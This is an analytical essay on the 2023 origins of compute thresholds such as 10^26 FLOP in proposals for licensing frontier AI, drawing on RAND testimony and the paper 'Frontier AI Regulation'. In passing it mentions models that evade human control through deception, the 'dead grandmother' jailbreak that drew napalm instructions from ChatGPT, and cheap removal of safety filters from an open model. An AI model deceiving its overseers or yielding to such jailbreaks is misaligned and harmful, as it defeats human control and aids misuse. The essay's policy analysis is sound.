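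*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for governing compute. The government could use it to see who was developing AI, influence who had access to powerful systems, and respond to violations. Heim, one of the four GovAI researchers who signed the paper, had been making a similar case since 2021. The paper proposed that companies report training runs above "a certain threshold", starting with a voluntary pilot for a few developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Companies could share information before and throughout training, a question of timing that the British reply had left open. Sellers of compute would have to identify customers who bought more than "some very large size".

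Schuett and colleagues were more cautious about licences than OpenAI or Microsoft. They thought licensing was promising and wanted policymakers to consider it seriously, but were uncertain whether the next generation of models would warrant it. They expected reviews to become stricter as companies used more compute, a principle they summarised as "more compute, more responsibility".

The CNAS response addressed the merits of a compute threshold most directly. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, observed that there was no reliable way to establish in advance whether a planned model would have a given dangerous capability. They suggested using its computational inputs instead, measured in FLOP, which had historically been "a decent proxy" for the breadth and depth of what models could do. A developer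 or regulator could calculate this number from the plans for a training run. The main drawback they named was algorithmic progress, so they wanted the government to keep its thresholds flexible and to pair them with tests of individual models.

They also cited research in which GPT-3 performed at human levels in writing persuasive messages about contentious political issues. This shows how difficult Altman's preferred threshold would have been to define. He had told Ossoff that a model able to persuade people would be a good candidate for a licence, but read literally, that could have covered GPT-3, a model from 2020. A persuasion threshold would have had to specify how persuasive a model must be, to whom, and compared with what.

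A threshold in FLOP would also help officials find the data centres able to perform that much computation within a certain time or budget. Performing 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation takes about 13,700 A100 chips over 90 days, or about 6,900 over 180 days. If officials tracked only data centres able to finish in 90 days, a developer could use a smaller, untracked one and train for longer.

Compute thresholds have another weakness, which Fist and colleagues described without connecting it to the threshold. Once people can download a model, they can fine-tune it (train it a little more on new examples), which can bring out dangerous abilities with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A threshold for new training runs would cover the company that trained the model but not the people who modified it, so safeguards would need to apply before release.

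| Proposal | Words that draw the line | Compute or capability | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | "above a certain scale" | Compute, by implication | Governments have insight into runs |
| Altman at the Senate, 16 May | "above a certain scale of capabilities" | Capability, with compute as the easier option | Licence, tests and audits |
| OpenAI, 22 May | "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" | Either | International inspection and audits |
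| Microsoft, 25 May | "a compute-based threshold" | Compute first, capability later | Licence and advance notice of large runs |
| OpenAI, 12 June | "a unique scale of computing resources" | Both | Registration and licence |
| Anthropic, June | "large AI training runs" | Size of run | Confidential registration |
| Schuett and colleagues, 7 July | "above a certain threshold" | Compute | Reporting, perhaps a licence later |
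| Fist and colleagues, 20 July | "technical thresholds" | Compute in FLOP, backed by tests | Tracking of data centres, minimum standards |

### Thresholds without numbers

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic gave no figure for the training runs they had in mind, and neither did Schuett and colleagues. Fist and colleagues named FLOP as the unit and recommended that the government set the thresholds in consultation with the experts who were building the models. In *Developing a National AI Strategy*, the Foundation for American Innovation proposed that developers register runs above "a sufficiently high threshold of compute" with an agency that would oversee outside safety audits. It used Google's PaLM, which was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as a benchmark for the threshold.

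Most of the others implied a threshold relative to the best models of the day. OpenAI wanted a licence for "future generations" of models. Schuett and colleagues thought regulation was warranted for models trained with substantially more compute than any model to date. If GPT-4 was the largest, a threshold that fitted these descriptions would have been above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could have been two or ten times that figure.

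Even that estimate was not available to everyone at the time. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so a government that wanted to set a threshold just above existing models would have needed the company's help. Microsoft offered to "share our specialized knowledge" to help governments define the threshold. The offer was useful, but it also meant that the firms due to be regulated would help decide which models the rules covered.

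### The charge that licences would protect large firms

When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked at the hearing what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. He feared rules that did little for safety and placed "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, warned that rules could let large companies grow larger and keep out competitors. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested that Congress instead let people sue AI companies for harm the companies caused.

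None of the three accused Altman of seeking this outcome. Marcus raised the point as an addition to Altman's remarks, which he fully agreed with, and later vouched for Altman's sincerity. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's commentary *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. At the hearing, the charge was mostly a prediction about what licensing would do, whatever its supporters intended.

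Altman had already told Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that a burden OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller firm. He wanted lighter rules for startups, open-source developers and independent researchers, though he thought they would still need some, since people could do great harm with a smaller model. OpenAI's founders took a similar position in their post on superintelligence, which proposed exempting models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits.

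The Foundation for American Innovation cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train, and a pitch deck in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more powerful. It saw these costs as a chance to regulate a handful of companies while few others could afford to compete with them. A company that can raise $100 million for a training run can probably also pay for a safety assessment. A startup that trained a model with as much compute as GPT-3 would have used about 1.5 percent of GPT-4's estimated total, far below any threshold set above GPT-4.

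The reply is weaker for a capability threshold, which Altman preferred. A small team that found a much more efficient method might build a model with a listed capability at modest cost, and would then need a licence. A compute threshold exempts small developers more clearly, because anyone who cannot afford a large training run cannot reach it. But the exemption stays clear only while the threshold stays high. As methods improve, a regulator concerned about capability has a reason to lower the threshold, and Altman had acknowledged that this might be necessary.

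A high threshold also would not exempt a company trying to overtake the leaders. It would reach the threshold just as it became a serious rival, and would then need permission from an agency whose rules the leaders had helped to write. Altman told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. If so, needing a licence would be a fairly small obstacle by comparison. Waiting for approval might still matter more than the fee, since a challenger could lose its chance to catch up if the regulator took six months to approve a training run.

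Microsoft's proposal raised a different competition issue because it would have licensed data centres as well as models. Exempting small AI developers would not help a small cloud company that had to meet new security and reporting standards before hosting a powerful model. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, argued that developers would still have several providers to choose from and could build their own facilities if they met the standards.

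The evidence about motive is mixed. Whittlestone, Heim and others at research institutes had called for reporting of large runs before Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, and GovAI's researchers continued to do so, although staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed some of the earlier submissions. IBM, a large firm, argued against regulating the technology at all. Altman's own position also changed. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he emphasised American entrepreneurship and the need to avoid "a silly mistake", in testimony that Fortune (2025) described as very different from his 2023 appearance. If he had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, he had more reason to want them in 2025, when OpenAI had more competitors, though he may have judged that Congress was no longer interested.

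## RAND's testimony to Congress: from 10^27 bit operations to 10^26 operations

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, suggested a numerical threshold to Congress four weeks before Altman discussed thresholds with senators. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that runs research centres for the US military and the Department of Homeland Security. Matheny testified in March, April and June 2023, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified in September. Both had worked on technology and security at the White House, and both gave their own opinions, not RAND's. They gave Congress figures for chips, training runs and models, and these figures changed over the course of their testimony. People at RAND later helped draft the October executive order.

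### From tracking hardware to reporting training runs

On 8 March, two days after the UK published its compute review, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told a Senate committee that the hardware used for AI was critical infrastructure that someone could steal or subvert. The fourth of his eight suggestions was that the government consider tracking where the hardware went and what people used it for, but he gave no figure for a compute threshold. He was worried partly because AI lacks the signs that help intelligence analysts tell harmless use from malicious use, though officials can look for large concentrations of chips.

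The figures came on 19 April. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, proposed that companies report the development or distribution of three things:

- computing clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips
- training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations
- trained models with more than 100 billion parameters

He offered these as examples, not firm recommendations. He wanted to keep advanced AI away from bad actors, so he paired the reports with export controls on chips and security requirements to prevent model theft. He also wanted the Defense Department to use its buying power to make its cloud providers identify all their customers, including those with no connection to the military, before training large AI models.

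Matheny did not state the numerical thresholds at the hearing. His opening statement referred only to clusters, runs and models "above a certain size", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). When answering questions, he went further than his written proposal and called for a licensing regime that took account of the compute used for models. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the panel, asked the witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

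### The Defense Production Act

Matheny's April proposal appears to be the earliest on record to use the Defense Production Act to require reports on compute. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to help the government direct industry for national defence, and has since widened the Act's definition of national defence several times. The Act was attractive because officials could require these reports without waiting for a new law.

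Matheny did not say which part of the Act he meant, but it was most likely section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo the Institute for Law & AI wrote after the executive order, identifies section 705 as the main provision the order relied on. The Commerce Department, which exercises this power for the President, has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

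A survey describes an industry at one moment, whereas Matheny wanted companies to report whenever they built a large cluster or trained a large model. The memo calls the order's continuing reports unusual, and cites President George H. W. Bush's 1992 statement that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". But it finds the main legal objections to the order unconvincing. The novelty of continuing reports made a court challenge more likely, but did not make the proposal unlawful.

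Alongside the Act, Matheny also told the senators that the Defense Department could help prevent developers from openly releasing models that adversaries might misuse. Under Section 705, officials would have learned that a release was coming, but they would have needed another power to block it. According to the memo, the Act's power to allocate materials and facilities could in theory support a partial licensing scheme, but no administration has used that power since the Cold War.

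### Why anyone would count bits

Compute is usually counted in plain operations, but a count of bit operations also reflects the length of the numbers, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts 16 times. Matheny did not define the unit or say why he chose it.

The most likely model for counting in bit operations is the US export rule of October 2022, which CNAS (2024) says imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of AI chips to China. The rule rated a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Sellers needed a licence to send a chip to China if the result was at least 4,800 trillion and the chip could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second.

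Counting bit operations suits chips because their speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a rule had counted plain operations without specifying a format, a manufacturer could have quoted whichever speed kept its chip below the limit. Multiplying by bit length gives 4,992 trillion for both formats, just above the limit.

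The case for counting bits is weaker for training runs. Suppose two developers train the same design on the same text, one with 16-bit numbers and the other with 8-bit numbers. They perform the same number of operations, but the second developer's bit count is half as large. If the two models turn out about equally capable, there is no good reason for their counts to differ, and developers could stay under a threshold by using lower precision. Counting plain operations has the opposite fault, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a much more precise 32-bit one. But a developer would find it harder to lower a plain count without changing the model or its data.

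If Matheny was using the export rule's method, the number of ordinary operations in his threshold depended on the format:

| Number format | Operations in 10^27 bit operations | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.25 × 10^26 | about 6 |
| 16-bit | 6.25 × 10^25 | about 3 |
| 32-bit | 3.1 × 10^25 | about 1.5 |

The best reading of the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 operations, because developers mostly used 16-bit numbers for large models in 2023. But engineers who study low-precision arithmetic often count bit operations by multiplying the lengths of the two numbers, which gives 256 for a 16-bit multiplication. By that definition, the threshold would have been only about 4 × 10^24 operations, and GPT-4 would have exceeded it by a factor of five. Matheny called for strong chip export controls in the same recommendation, so he more likely meant the export rule's method,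 but a law would have had to specify which one to use.

### June: 10^26 operations

On 22 June, Matheny gave the House Science Committee a revised list in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He kept the examples of 1,000 chips and 100 billion parameters but changed the figure for training runs to 10^26 operations and dropped the word "bit". This time he also said the number aloud, as "10 to the 26th operations" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act and just asked the government to require the reports.

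Matheny's June threshold of 10^26 operations was probably higher than his April threshold of 10^27 bit operations. Training with 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers takes 1.6 × 10^27 bit operations, 60 percent more than the April figure. If Matheny had still meant bit operations in June, the new threshold would have been about 6 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, less than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute. That is unlikely, because Alstott built on Matheny's June statement in later testimony and said 10^26 was well above any existing system.

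Matheny did not explain the change. Someone may have converted 10^27 bit operations to 16-bit operations, which gives about 6 × 10^25, and rounded that to 10^26, but no document confirms this.

His argument also changed, from stressing theft and foreign adversaries in April to arguing in June that safety rules would help American companies, as they had helped the aviation and pharmaceutical industries, and that a major AI accident could cost the United States its lead. He also wanted developers to assess risks before training and test models before release, but his written statement did not tie these duties to 10^26 or any other figure.

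### September: Alstott's six recommendations

Matheny returned to the subject in August in a Washington Post article. According to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), he called for oversight of AI at three stages: hardware, training and deployment. Alstott used almost the same three stages on 19 September before a Senate homeland security subcommittee, and for the first time attached heavy duties to RAND's numbers. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations:

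1. **Large clusters.** Operators of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips would report them to the government and keep them secure. They would also have to identify anyone running a computation large enough to be a training run for a powerful AI.
2. **Security of models.** Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect them from theft and leaks during and after training. The duty would also apply to whoever ran the hardware.
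3. **Independent assessment.** The same models would go through an outside review of whether they threatened national security. It would include a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals during training and a safety review before release. The government could hold back a model until its developer had fixed any serious problems.
4. **Sharing of problems.** Companies and government would get a legal "safe harbor" in which to tell each other about safety and security flaws.
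5. **Gene synthesis customers.** Companies that make genetic material to order, or sell machines that make it, would have to know who their customers were.
6. **Gene synthesis orders.** Suppliers would screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), for its potential to cause disease.

The third recommendation was effectively a licensing requirement, since a developer could not go ahead with a model that failed its review. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The last recommendation resembled a compute threshold because it used something a supplier can easily measure, the length of a piece of DNA, to determine which orders need a closer look.

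Alstott wrote that 10^26 operations was "several times larger than any AI system made before". He gave no source, but the threshold was nearly five times outsiders' estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. His description would be wrong only if the true number were more than double that estimate. The margin narrowed that December, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, which outsiders put at about 5 × 10^25 operations.

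In his spoken testimony, Alstott left out the number and said the threshold could be models several times larger than any existing AI, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). The two thresholds matched that day, but only the relative one would have risen once someone trained a larger model.

Senator Mitt Romney of Utah doubted that senators could work out the technical safeguards themselves and asked who should be in charge. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most AI. For example, the Transportation Department could handle self-driving cars. But he said no agency had clear authority over an AI likely to kill millions of people, and he suggested a new independent agency or the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

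### How long the chips would have needed

The chip and compute figures covered very different groups. The table shows how long clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 chips would have needed to reach each compute threshold at 30 percent utilisation. It includes the A100 and its faster successor, the H100, which has a top speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The 10^27 column uses the export rule's method of counting bits.

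| Cluster | Time to 10^27 bit operations | Time to 10^26 operations (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A100s | 21 years | 34 years |
| 10,000 A100s | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 6.7 years | 10.7 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 8 months | 13 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips was therefore far too small for a training run that Matheny would have made reportable. But 1,000 A100s could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, more than twice what GPT-3 took, so reports on clusters of that size would have given officials a broad picture of who could train large models, including many universities and smaller companies. The UK's planned 3,000-chip research facility would have been above Matheny's 1,000-chip figure.

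Alstott's threshold of 10,000 chips would have excluded most of these operators while still covering clusters much too small to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a practical time. Finishing such a run in 90 days would have taken about 43,000 H100s. A developer could have avoided reporting by splitting the work across five clusters of 9,000 chips, though training one model across separate sites was difficult in 2023.

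Counting chips also doesn't account for differences in chip speed, a problem that counting bit operations was meant to avoid. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so a limit of 10,000 chips allows about three times as much unreported computing power after operators upgrade from A100s to H100s. Neither witness specified how fast a chip had to be to count toward the limit.

### Models below the thresholds

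In his August article, Matheny cited the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA as a warning, because Meta could not remove the copies from the internet. His thresholds for models and training runs would not have covered LLaMA. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and, by the usual formula, took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than 1 percent of either compute threshold. Meta would have had to report only its cluster of about 2,000 A100s. The older and weaker GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have exceeded the parameter threshold.

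Alstott's testimony had a similar gap. He wrote that existing AI models could already help people without state backing carry out biological attacks, yet he set his compute threshold above every existing model. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who chaired the hearing, cited a researcher who said his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting a Meta model to explain how to develop a biological weapon. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was less worried about such advice, saying the information was already very easy to obtain and that screening DNA orders was probably a higher priority.

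When Hassan questioned him, Alstott was more careful than in his written statement. He said RAND was still working out how large the risk was, and was running an experiment to compare how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. He expected the danger to grow as models improved, which is a reason to set a threshold for future models. His proposals on gene synthesis were the most useful for models that people could already download. A supplier that screens its orders can catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it using a model trained with 10^26 operations, a much smaller model or no AI at all.

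## The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" and its example of 10^26 FLOP

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper by 24 authors, used the figure of 10^26 operations two weeks after Matheny gave Congress the same figure. OpenAI posted the paper on its website on 6 July 2023. Most of it is about why and how governments should regulate the most capable models. The figure appears only in a footnote and an appendix, as an example and not as a recommendation.

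Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution, led the group with Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Jess Whittlestone of CLTR. The other 18 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab, Tim Fist of CNAS, several academics, and two people from the law firm Akin Gump.

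All five signatories of the March reply to the UK's compute review contributed to the paper, Anderljung, Whittlestone and Avin as authors and Heim and Sastry as commenters. The paper states that group's ideas more fully, so it should not count as independent support for them. It is also weak evidence of what the AI companies wanted. Some authors only edited a draft or attended a workshop on it, and according to a note, being listed did not mean agreeing with every claim or speaking for an employer.

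### A definition based on danger

The authors defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. By that they meant major physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or accident. Their examples were models that could:

- help a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
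- produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, with little instruction
- carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evade human control through deception

A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. RAND tried to measure this difference in its biological weapons experiment.

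The definition covers models that *could* have such capabilities because many of the proposed duties would apply before anyone knew what a model could do. The authors thought that no model in use had reached this level but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought existing laws, amended where necessary, could more easily deal with them. For example, someone who builds a system to search for toxic molecules intends the harm or can foresee it.

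This definition states the concern well, but a regulator can't apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. As a first way to find candidates, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested looking at models trained with some very large amount of compute. A footnote added that this could mean more compute than any model to date had used, and that 10^26 FLOP seemed to meet that test. It cited an Our World in Data chart based on data from Sevilla and colleagues. The paper gave no fuller explanation of the number, which was a round figure above everything on the chart.

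Some of the paper's authors preferred instead to define frontier AI development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example by training a model with more compute than any system already deployed. A regulator could apply this definition without first judging how dangerous a model might be, but would have to cover the largest models even if they turned out to be harmless.

### Three reasons to regulate developers

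"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that rules about particular uses of AI would miss some of the most serious risks, for three reasons. It called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's abilities can jump suddenly, as Wei and colleagues described, and they can also keep growing after training as users find better ways to phrase requests and companies fine-tune the model or connect it to tools such as search engines.

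In a January 2024 article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek noted that GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to think step by step improved its answers. This improvement required no further training, so it would not have changed GPT-3's training compute.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers also often lack the context to tell whether a request is harmful, since a propagandist and an advertising copywriter might ask for much the same text.

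The proliferation problem arose because training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. They could get one through open release, theft or imitation. LLaMA's parameters were on public websites within about a week of its announcement. OpenFold, an openly available system similar to DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, appeared about two years after it.

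"Frontier AI Regulation" also cites Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on examples of an OpenAI model's output, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, the method did not seem to match the larger model's capabilities.

Theft is the best reason to start regulating during training. A rule that applied only on release would do nothing about a model stolen before then.

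### From standards to licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* described three building blocks for a regulatory system. The government would support a process for writing safety standards, collect information about developers' work, and make sure they met the standards. The first standards would cover risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release restrictions based on the assessed risk, and regular reassessment after release, perhaps every three months. Officials could get this information from mandatory reports, audits and whistleblowers.

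"Frontier AI Regulation" listed increasingly severe measures to secure compliance. Companies might begin by regulating themselves and getting certified. A government authority could then publicly name violators, fine them or keep them out of the market. The strictest measure was to require a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly a second one to develop it.

The argument for requiring a licence to develop a model was partly that the model could be stolen. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and might never release a model built to create other products. A licence could require good security and a risk assessment before training began. "Frontier AI Regulation" cited two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

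"Frontier AI Regulation" also quoted Matheny's April call for licensing in a footnote. But it argued that licences were warranted only for the riskiest activities, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could place an excessive burden on developers. It warned that rushed rules might become outdated but hard to change, and called for governments to invest first in standards and tests.

"Frontier AI Regulation" noted in another footnote that a regulator could license either the activity or the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to aim frontier AI rules at large developers instead of models or uses.

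### What a legal definition would need

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a law and discussed possible replacements in Appendix A. According to the paper, the law should cover only models that there was good reason to believe could be dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a model would be covered. A test of the finished model comes too late if some duties apply before training.

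Anderljung gave the same reason in an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published on 10 July. He said regulators needed to identify systems "before they're developed without having to test them once they actually exist".

An expert agency could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and update it. Developers would then know which capabilities mattered, but not which of their planned models would have them. The agency might also keep adding to the list until it overburdened developers, which the paper called "regulatory creep". A legislature could limit this by telling the agency what to consider, such as how likely and how large the harm would be, but those estimates would be difficult and contentious.

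"Frontier AI Regulation" stated that there was no rigorous way to tell in advance which training runs could produce a dangerous model. It discussed several options but did not make "a definite recommendation".

### 10^26 as a trigger and as an exemption

The simplest option in "Frontier AI Regulation" was for the law to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The paper lists the rule's simplicity and objectivity as advantages. Developers could apply it to a planned run, since they plan their compute carefully for technical and financial reasons. A company that could afford so much compute could probably also afford to comply.

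Later in its appendix, "Frontier AI Regulation" uses the same number for an exemption. It predicts that any definition will cover too many models, so it proposes clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. A blanket exemption for models trained with less than "(say)" 10^26 FLOP could be a starting point, it says. This would mainly protect small and academic developers, whose models, according to the paper, would probably add very little to the overall risk.

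| Training compute | 10^26 as a trigger | 10^26 as an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered by this rule, though the law could add another test that covers it | Exempt, whatever else is known about the model |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered only if it meets the rest of the definition |

A trigger at 10^26 FLOP would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while an exemption below that level would still let a regulator decide that the model was harmless. The exemption would apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP even if it could help a novice make a weapon. With the trigger, lawmakers could still cover that model another way, perhaps through a list of capabilities.

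The two rules also need different evidence, since a trigger requires only a reasonable suspicion about large models, while an exemption requires confidence that smaller ones are safe. In support of the trigger, scaling research showed that models trained with more compute had broader and better capabilities, and "Frontier AI Regulation" inferred that they were also more likely to have dangerous ones. Nobody could check that inference because, according to the paper, no broadly capable model seemed to have reached the dangerous level. Anderljung and Korinek later called compute a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk.

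The evidence for the exemption was weaker. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, the largest known model, had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody had experience with models between that level and 10^26. "Frontier AI Regulation" also argued that regulators should assume the next generation could be dangerous, but a next-generation model could easily have used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Google's Gemini Ultra apparently did five months later.

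The exemption would look even more generous today, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would qualify for it. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls the exemption "initial", so it was presumably meant to be revised.

Governments mostly used compute to trigger regulatory requirements. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes President Biden's October 2023 executive order as the first real-world example of a compute threshold.

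### What 10^26 FLOP would have cost

In a footnote to the exemption, "Frontier AI Regulation" estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost "nearly or more than" $100 million in compute alone. It based this on estimates of how many operations a dollar could buy from Epoch AI and a January 2022 report by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At $100 million, the run would get about 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

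At 30 percent utilisation, an A100 performs about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, which would cost 34 cents at that price. An H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^18, which would cost just over a dollar. Both hourly prices are low. A developer paying a dollar an hour for each A100 would have spent about $300 million to reach 10^26 FLOP.

GPT-4's training cost provides another rough check. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, its estimated compute would have cost about $21 million, but the Foundation for American Innovation cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training it. If all of that paid for the final run, a dollar bought only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP would have cost nearly $500 million. Some of the money may have gone to experiments or staff, in which case 10^26 FLOP would have cost less. Reaching the threshold in 2023 probably cost between $100 million and $500 million.

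Any figure in this range supports the paper's claim that the exemption would protect academics. The UK's planned research facility, with 3,000 A100s, would have needed about 11 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold protects small developers less each year.

### A threshold that falls

"Frontier AI Regulation" described the main drawback of a fixed threshold as the risk that algorithmic progress would make models below it more likely to be dangerous over time. The paper suggested that the threshold could fall automatically, by a formula based on how well new models performed on standard tests. US law adjusts many dollar amounts for inflation in a similar way.

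"Frontier AI Regulation" does not include a formula for lowering the threshold as developers need less compute to get the same results. If the compute needed halved each year and the threshold fell to match, it would drop from 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25 after one year and to 1.25 × 10^25 after three, which is below GPT-4's estimated training compute.

The formula would have been hard to apply in 2023. To measure how much more efficient methods had become, a regulator would need to know both how well a new model performed and how much compute its developer had used. The leading companies had stopped publishing their compute use. A reporting requirement would reveal it for models above the threshold, but the most informative cases would be efficient models below the threshold. Standard tests also measure general skill, which might not improve at the same rate as a specific skill such as designing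 pathogens.

A falling threshold also weakens the protection for small developers. If the price of compute halved every two years as well, after four years the threshold would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and a run at the threshold would cost about $1.6 million, down from $100 million. Many universities and startups could afford that. The regulator would then have to either regulate them or exempt models that might be as capable as the ones it had originally worried about.

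The threshold for academics that Anderljung and Heim suggested in 2022 would have risen with the compute of the leading models, to keep track of who was near the front. The 2023 threshold would instead have fallen, to track a fixed level of capability. "Frontier AI Regulation" also recognised that what counts as a frontier model might change as society improved its defences, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

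### Open models just below the threshold

A second weakness was that one developer could openly release a model trained with less compute than the threshold, and another could continue training it until the total passed the threshold. For example, a company might release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and someone else might add 2 × 10^25. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold.

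With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. Even the lower figure would not have covered LLaMA. "Frontier AI Regulation" did not specify what the requirements would be.

Continuing a large run is an expensive way to make a model more dangerous. In the example above, the extra training would cost about $20 million at the paper's price. Anderljung and Korinek later cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models with less than $200 of resources. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, $200 buys 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or two millionths of the threshold. A cumulative compute threshold would not catch this kind of modification, so any requirements for open release would have to account for it.

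### Comparing new models with safe ones

"Frontier AI Regulation" also considered a definition with no fixed number. A regulator would identify the most capable models that tests had shown to be safe, and the rules would apply only to models expected to be more capable than those. OpenAI's June proposal for licences had used a similar definition. The definition would adapt quickly, and as larger models passed their tests, the rules would cover fewer new ones.

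It is difficult to predict which new model will be more capable. "Frontier AI Regulation" describes two hypothetical models, A and B. A used more compute and data, but B used a better algorithm, so B might be more dangerous. Chinchilla's results had already shown how this could happen, and tests showing that Gopher was safe would not have established whether Chinchilla was safe.

A regulator would therefore have to tell trivial differences between models from important ones, using technical details that companies want to keep secret. This seems a stronger objection than any the authors raised against the compute trigger. Anderljung was more optimistic in the interview, saying that developers tend to increase compute, improve their data and adopt new algorithms at the same time. If so, compute will usually identify the most capable models.

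"Frontier AI Regulation" also describes a possible safety standard under which developers might have to avoid large jumps in capability. The standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for algorithmic progress. If GPT-4 were that model and the limit were three times its compute, the next model could use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

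### Earlier figures

There seems to be no public proposal for a 10^26 threshold from before June 2023. Matheny's testimony on 22 June came before the paper, which is the earliest known document to set out arguments for and against the number. The paper's authors had held a workshop on a draft, so they may have settled on 10^26 before Matheny spoke. They thanked neither Matheny nor Alstott in the acknowledgements, and no document shows that either group took the number from the other.

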